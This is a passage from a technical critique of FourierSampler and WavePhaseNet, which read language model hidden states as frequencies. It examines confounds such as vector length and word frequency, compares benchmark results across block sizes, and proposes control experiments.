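At token 1, the low- and high-frequency energies add up to 0.625, not 1. The definition $1 - r_t$ therefore gives a high-frequency ratio of 0.94, although the high-frequency part has only 0.56 units of energy. The other tokens start with zero energy but receive some from token 1 through the filter, so their $r_t$ divides by zero. A token close to zero can have an arbitrarily large $r_t$, which makes its high-frequency ratio negative.

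The ratio also depends on the other tokens. If the first token's value is 1, its ratio is 1 when the channel is (1, 1, 1, 1), 0 when it is (1, −1, 1, −1) and 16 when it is (1, 5, 5, 5).

The shares would sum to 1 if the definition used $l_t \cdot h_t$ in place of $\|l_t\|^2$ and $g_t \cdot h_t$ in place of $\|g_t\|^2$. This splits each token's cross term equally between the bands. Token 1 then has shares of 0.25 and 0.75. A share can still be negative, and it is undefined for a token whose hidden state is zero.

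### What the ratio measures in shuffled states

Randomly shuffling a long text's hidden states before filtering them would help show how much of the ratio concerns frequency. The shuffle would remove any slow variation along the text, but tokens would still differ in their ratios.

Let $\bar h$ be the average hidden state, $M$ the average squared length of the hidden states, and $u_t$ the token's deviation from $\bar h$. The filter passes $\bar h$ unchanged and halves $u_t$. It also lets in a mixture of the other tokens' deviations, with an expected energy equal to a quarter of their average squared length. Adding these up gives an expected ratio of about

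$$\frac14 + \frac{M}{4\|h_t\|^2} + \frac{h_t \cdot \bar h}{2\|h_t\|^2}$$

A token's ratio depends only on the length of its vector and how close that vector is to the average vector. If the average is zero, a token with a vector of typical length has a ratio of 0.5, which is the threshold between the groups. A vector half as long gives a ratio of 1.25, and one twice as long gives 0.31. Short vectors therefore count as low-frequency and long ones as high-frequency, even though the signal contains no slow variation beyond chance.

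If all vectors have the same length, the formula reduces to one half plus half the token's average cosine similarity to the tokens in the text. A token near the average vector then counts as low-frequency because the average belongs to the low band. The earlier point about shared offset vectors applies to each token separately.

In a real text, a token's immediate neighbours affect its ratio most. For unrelated vectors, about 81% of the energy that leaks in from other tokens comes from the two adjacent ones. A word with a short vector will have a particularly high ratio if both its neighbours have long vectors, even though it differs sharply from them.

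Splitting the cross term equally removes the $M$ term from the formula and with it most of the dependence on length. The result still depends on the average vector, which the analyst would have to subtract from every token before filtering.

### Common words and grammatical words

Conjunctions and prepositions could have high ratios simply because they are common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) notes that determiners, prepositions and punctuation are mostly tokens that occur very often. Comparing prepositions with nouns therefore also compares common words with rarer ones.

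There is some evidence that common words have the two properties that raise the ratio. Earlier studies summarized in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) found that less informative words typically have shorter vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that common tokens have significantly shorter embeddings than rare ones. There is less evidence that common words are close to the average. When the average internal state of an experimental model in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) is converted into word predictions, the top ten include the comma, "and", "the", "in", "to" and "a".

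None of these measurements comes from the last layer of a diffusion language model. However, *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) finds that BERT's preference for common words enters at the final prediction step. The hidden states just before that step are nearly perpendicular to the direction that encodes how common a word is, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. So common words are a plausible explanation for FourierSampler's count, but this needs a direct test.

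Where one reads the hidden states also matters. Many models normalize the last layer's output before predicting words. This makes the vectors similar in length, so a token's ratio in the shuffled baseline depends mainly on how close its vector is to the average. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the average cosine similarity between two words in GPT-2's last layer is almost 1. With such vectors, nearly every token would have a ratio close to 1, and a threshold of 0.5 would put almost all of them in the low group.

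Word class also correlates with properties that don't involve frequency analysis. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) described each token by how many independent directions its nearest neighbours in vector space occupy at each layer, and by how those neighbours change between layers. A simple classifier given these numbers from four models separated grammatical words from content words with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% when the researchers shuffled each token's numbers. It identified which of seven word classes a token belonged to with 52.9% accuracy, compared with 17.1% after shuffling. Separating conjunctions from nouns therefore doesn't set frequency energy apart from other measures.

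The same study suggests a different reason why grammatical words might carry slow variation. Vallisa and colleagues averaged the vectors of the determiners, pronouns and prepositions in each of 928 medical abstracts and trained a classifier to identify the specialty, such as oncology or neurology. In the early layers of two models that read text in both directions, the classifier was far less accurate with these words than with content words. Around layer 19, its accuracy rose sharply and almost matched that for content words, because words like "the" and "of" now carried information about the abstract's subject. If this happens in LLaDA, the diffusion model that He, Wang and colleagues mainly use, a preposition's slow component might reflect what the text is about rather than the preposition's place in the text's structure.

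### Decoding from low to high frequencies

FourierSampler fills in the text one block at a time, usually 64 tokens. At each step it transforms the current block's hidden states, keeps a narrow window of frequency bins, and inverts the transform. The window starts at the lowest frequencies and slides to the highest as decoding proceeds. Each token's score is its energy in the filtered signal divided by the highest token energy in the block. FourierSampler multiplies this score by a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and adds the result to the model's confidence in its prediction. The weight is larger when the model's confidence varies little between positions.

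Unlike the low-frequency ratio, this score doesn't divide by the token's own energy. A very long vector therefore scores well in every window, whereas long vectors tend to count as high-frequency under the ratio. For this reason, the word-class count can't predict which tokens the sampler will select. The count also uses complete paragraphs, while the sampler selects from positions whose words the model hasn't yet fixed.

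Early in a block, the score can hardly distinguish a word from its neighbours. For LLaDA1.5-8B, the first window contains bins 0 to 5 of a 64-token block, so its shortest wave has a period of about 13 tokens. If one token had all the energy in the block, its immediate neighbours would still get 91% of its score, and tokens two places away would get 67%. With the wider window used for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the immediate neighbours would get 59%. The score favours a stretch of text, so choosing "if" over the word beside it depends heavily on the model's confidence.

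These are the results for LLaDA1.5-8B, in per cent. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and MBPP and HumanEval contain programming tasks:

| Decoding method | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | HumanEval | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By confidence | 79.83 | 41.40 | 42.02 | 40.85 | 46.91 |
| PC-Sampler (fixed rules) | 81.20 | 43.00 | 51.36 | 39.02 | 47.13 |
| Guided by a reward model | 80.67 | 42.00 | 43.19 | 39.63 | 47.11 |
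| FourierSampler | 81.80 | 44.20 | 50.58 | 43.29 | 50.93 |

The average includes Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle on which FourierSampler did 14.1% better than plain decoding and PC-Sampler did 30.8% worse. FourierSampler also raised the average for three other diffusion models by 6.5% to 7.4%.

The largest gain in the table is on MBPP, where the scores correspond to 257 problems. FourierSampler solves 22 more of them than plain decoding and two fewer than PC-Sampler. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, it solves four more than plain decoding.

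Much of the MBPP gain comes from a poor starting point. He, Wang and colleagues also varied the block size:

| Block size | MBPP, by confidence | MBPP, FourierSampler | GSM8K, by confidence | GSM8K, FourierSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49.03 | 48.25 | 80.82 | 81.05 |
| 32 | 49.81 | 51.36 | 80.06 | 80.36 |
| 64 | 42.02 | 50.58 | 79.83 | 81.80 |
| 128 | 37.74 | 44.75 | 68.16 | 72.55 |

Plain decoding reaches 49.81 on MBPP with blocks half as long. With each method at its best block size, FourierSampler leads by 1.6 points on MBPP and 1.0 on GSM8K. He, Wang and colleagues say the gains are larger in longer blocks because a longer signal lets the Fourier transform locate low-frequency information more accurately. But plain decoding also gets worse in longer blocks, which leaves more room for any correction to help. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* reports that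 other hand-designed decoding rules also get worse as blocks get longer.

The width of the frequency window also affects benchmark scores. LLaDA1.5-8B scores 50.58 on MBPP when the window covers 20% of the bins, but 42.80 at 40% and 43.00 at 60%, hardly better than plain decoding. GSM8K scores vary less, at 81.80, 81.35 and 81.05 for the same widths. He, Wang and colleagues chose the width for each model by its performance on downstream tasks, so the reported gains are probably somewhat inflated.

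The ablations vary the weight, the window width and the block size. They don't test a window that slides from high to low frequencies, a window that jumps at random, or a score based on unfiltered energy. So the results show that adding this score can help, but not that moving from low to high frequencies is the reason.

In a plot of the method writing a Fibonacci function, keywords appear before variable names and numbers. In the second block, "else" and "return" come before "fib" and "n". But the keywords are at positions 33 and 37 and the other two tokens are at 45 and 47, so decoding from left to right would also produce this order. There is no matching plot for plain decoding on the same prompt.

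### Why the order might matter without frequencies

Confidence-based decoding has known weaknesses that almost any added score might reduce. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that it tends to fill in a text from both ends inward, so the answer to a problem can appear before the reasoning. About 40% of its choices are also common tokens such as spaces, full stops and "the", compared with about 20% in a left-to-right model.

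Their remedy is PC-Sampler, since renamed UNCODE. It favours earlier positions and multiplies the model's confidence by a factor that is smaller for more common words. The second rule works against decoding common grammatical words first, yet PC-Sampler has the best MBPP score in the table above. In their own tests on seven benchmarks, adding the common-word rule raised the average score by 2.3 to 2.7 points, while removing the position rule lowered it by 7.8 to 9.2 points. When Huang and colleagues made the sampler reject common tokens, accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily with the share rejected.

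Connectives such as "therefore" seem to need the opposite treatment. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that confidence-based decoding tends to postpone "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since" because the model is unsure what kind of step should come next. By the time it fills them in, the text on both sides is in place and the connective only has to fit between them. A model that must write from left to right has to choose a direction at that point, so repeated attempts explore more solutions. With 1,024 attempts per problem, 21.3% of HumanEval problems were solved only by left-to-right decoding, and 0.6% only by free-order decoding.

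Uncertainty alone could therefore explain any benefit from deciding connectives earlier. FourierSampler may lead the model to decide them earlier, but using a plain list of connectives might have the same effect. The findings also show that "structural words" is too broad a category for choosing the order in which to fill in words, since the model fills in "the" too early and "therefore" too late.

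He, Wang and colleagues also point to image generators, which form the overall layout before the fine detail. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes that order to training, which adds noise to images. The noise overwhelms the high frequencies first, so a model that learns to reverse the process restores the low frequencies first. Diffusion language models like LLaDA instead learn from texts in which each token is equally likely to be masked. Random masking disturbs all frequencies about equally, and word embeddings have a nearly flat spectrum, at least in RoBERTa, so there is no similar reason for high frequencies to disappear first. Dieleman had already asked in *Diffusion language models* (2023) what "high frequency" would even mean in language.

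### Whether the model encodes a role by frequency

The last layer is a poor place to look for such a code. After it, the model predicts the word at each position from that position's hidden state alone, and the next decoding step starts again from the tokens. A token's low-frequency part also depends on the hidden states of other tokens, which the model doesn't combine in the prediction step. Replacing the last-layer states of a word's neighbours could therefore change the word's ratio from 0 to 16, as in the four-token example, without changing the model's prediction for that word.

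A frequency code for isolated words is also hard to construct. Suppose a channel is 1 at keywords and 0 elsewhere. At a keyword with no others nearby, the low half of the spectrum contains only half the value and a quarter of the energy, so the channel would push the keyword toward the high group. A slowly varying signal can mark a passage, such as a function body or a quotation, but a signal that distinguishes "if" from the next token has to change between the two.

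Other work links grammar to high frequencies. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that part-of-speech probes rely most on high frequencies. Luo and colleagues found that the slowest 1% of the sparse-autoencoder features they studied respond to sustained topics, while the faster half respond to particular strings, local syntax and recurring templates. These results don't contradict the WikiText count, because most of a conjunction's energy could be at low frequencies even if the part that identifies it as a conjunction is at high frequencies. But they are evidence against assuming that grammatical information is in the frequencies with the most energy.

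### WavePhaseNet

Kasubuchi and Fukiya (2026), in *WavePhaseNet*, make the stronger claim that the Fourier transform divides a text into levels of meaning. They assign topic and intent to low frequencies, discourse structure to middle frequencies, and syntax and expression to high frequencies. Their placement of syntax is nearly the reverse of FourierSampler's. They propose a network that would reduce false statements by fixing the low frequencies as a summary and generating the high frequencies from it.

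The main evidence is a worked example that represents the words "Japan's capital is Tokyo" as a small table of made-up numbers. Kasubuchi and Fukiya transform the table, invert the transform and recover the original numbers. They take this as support for assigning meanings to frequency bands, but the transform is invertible for any numbers, including random ones.

They also call it "mathematically guaranteed" that the constant component represents the sentence's topic or intent, but the mathematics guarantees only that it is the average. With fixed word vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, although they describe different events.

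In a second step, the paper keeps bin 0, halves bins 1 and 3, and deletes bin 2, which it assigns to abrupt syntax such as negation. But on four tokens, bin 2 is the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, and a "not" at one position would spread over all four bins. The example also contains arithmetic errors. The correct filtered values for the first channel are (0.875, 0.375, 0.625, 1.125), but the paper lists 0.125 and 0.875 for the middle two.

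Kasubuchi and Fukiya also argue from Zipf's law, which says that the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. They infer that energy must fall roughly in proportion to one over frequency, and that about 3,000 of GPT-4's estimated 24,576 dimensions are enough to preserve meaning. But Zipf's law can't determine the spectrum, because shuffling the words of a book destroys any slow variation in fixed word vectors without affecting the law. The argument also confuses frequencies with dimensions of the hidden state, since a transform along the text gives one frequency per token, not one per dimension. The stated percentages also don't follow from the formula, which gives at least 70% of the energy at 1,024 dimensions where the paper lists 55–60%.

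Kasubuchi and Fukiya state a spectral slope for GPT-4 without giving the underlying data. They describe experiments that would remove parts of their method one at a time, but report no results from them. WavePhaseNet is therefore a proposal and adds no evidence that frequencies in trained models correspond to levels of meaning.

### Tests that would decide

The simplest control for the correlation with word class is to shuffle each text's hidden states many times, average each token's ratio across the shuffles, and subtract that average from its ratio in the original order. The shuffled ratio captures the effects of vector length and closeness to the average vector. If conjunctions and nouns still differ after the subtraction, the order of the tokens matters, though the lengths of the neighbouring vectors could also contribute.

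Comparing the same word in different roles would hold constant its identity and how common it is overall. "That" joins clauses in "she said that he left" and points to an object in "that car". "Return" is a keyword in a line of Python and an ordinary word in a comment beside it. If the ratio reflects structural role, it should be higher for the joining "that" and for the keyword "return" than for their other uses, in sentences where the neighbouring vectors have similar lengths. A second test would compare rare connectives such as "whereas" with common nouns such as "time". The ratio should be higher for "whereas" if it reflects structural role, and higher for "time" if it reflects how common a word is.

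Testing the decoding order requires versions of FourierSampler that differ only in the window's path. The window could slide from high to low frequencies, visit the same positions in random order, or stay still. Of two other versions, one could use unfiltered energy and another a smooth random score unrelated to the hidden states. Each version's block size and window width should be tuned separately on problems outside the final test. A version that favours words from a list of connectives would show whether the method needs a Fourier transform.

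Testing whether the model itself uses frequency to represent a token's role requires an intervention before the last layer, while attention can still combine tokens. One could add a low-frequency disturbance to the hidden states of a middle layer and, in a separate run, a high-frequency disturbance of equal energy, leaving the constant component unchanged in both. The model would then predict masked words, including connectives and nouns that are equally hard to predict without a disturbance. If the model represents structure in low frequencies, the low-frequency disturbance should impair predictions of connectives relatively more, and the high-frequency disturbance those of nouns. If both disturbances impair predictions of the two kinds of word in the same proportion, the low-frequency ratio may still be useful for sorting words, but it wouldn't describe how the model represents their roles.
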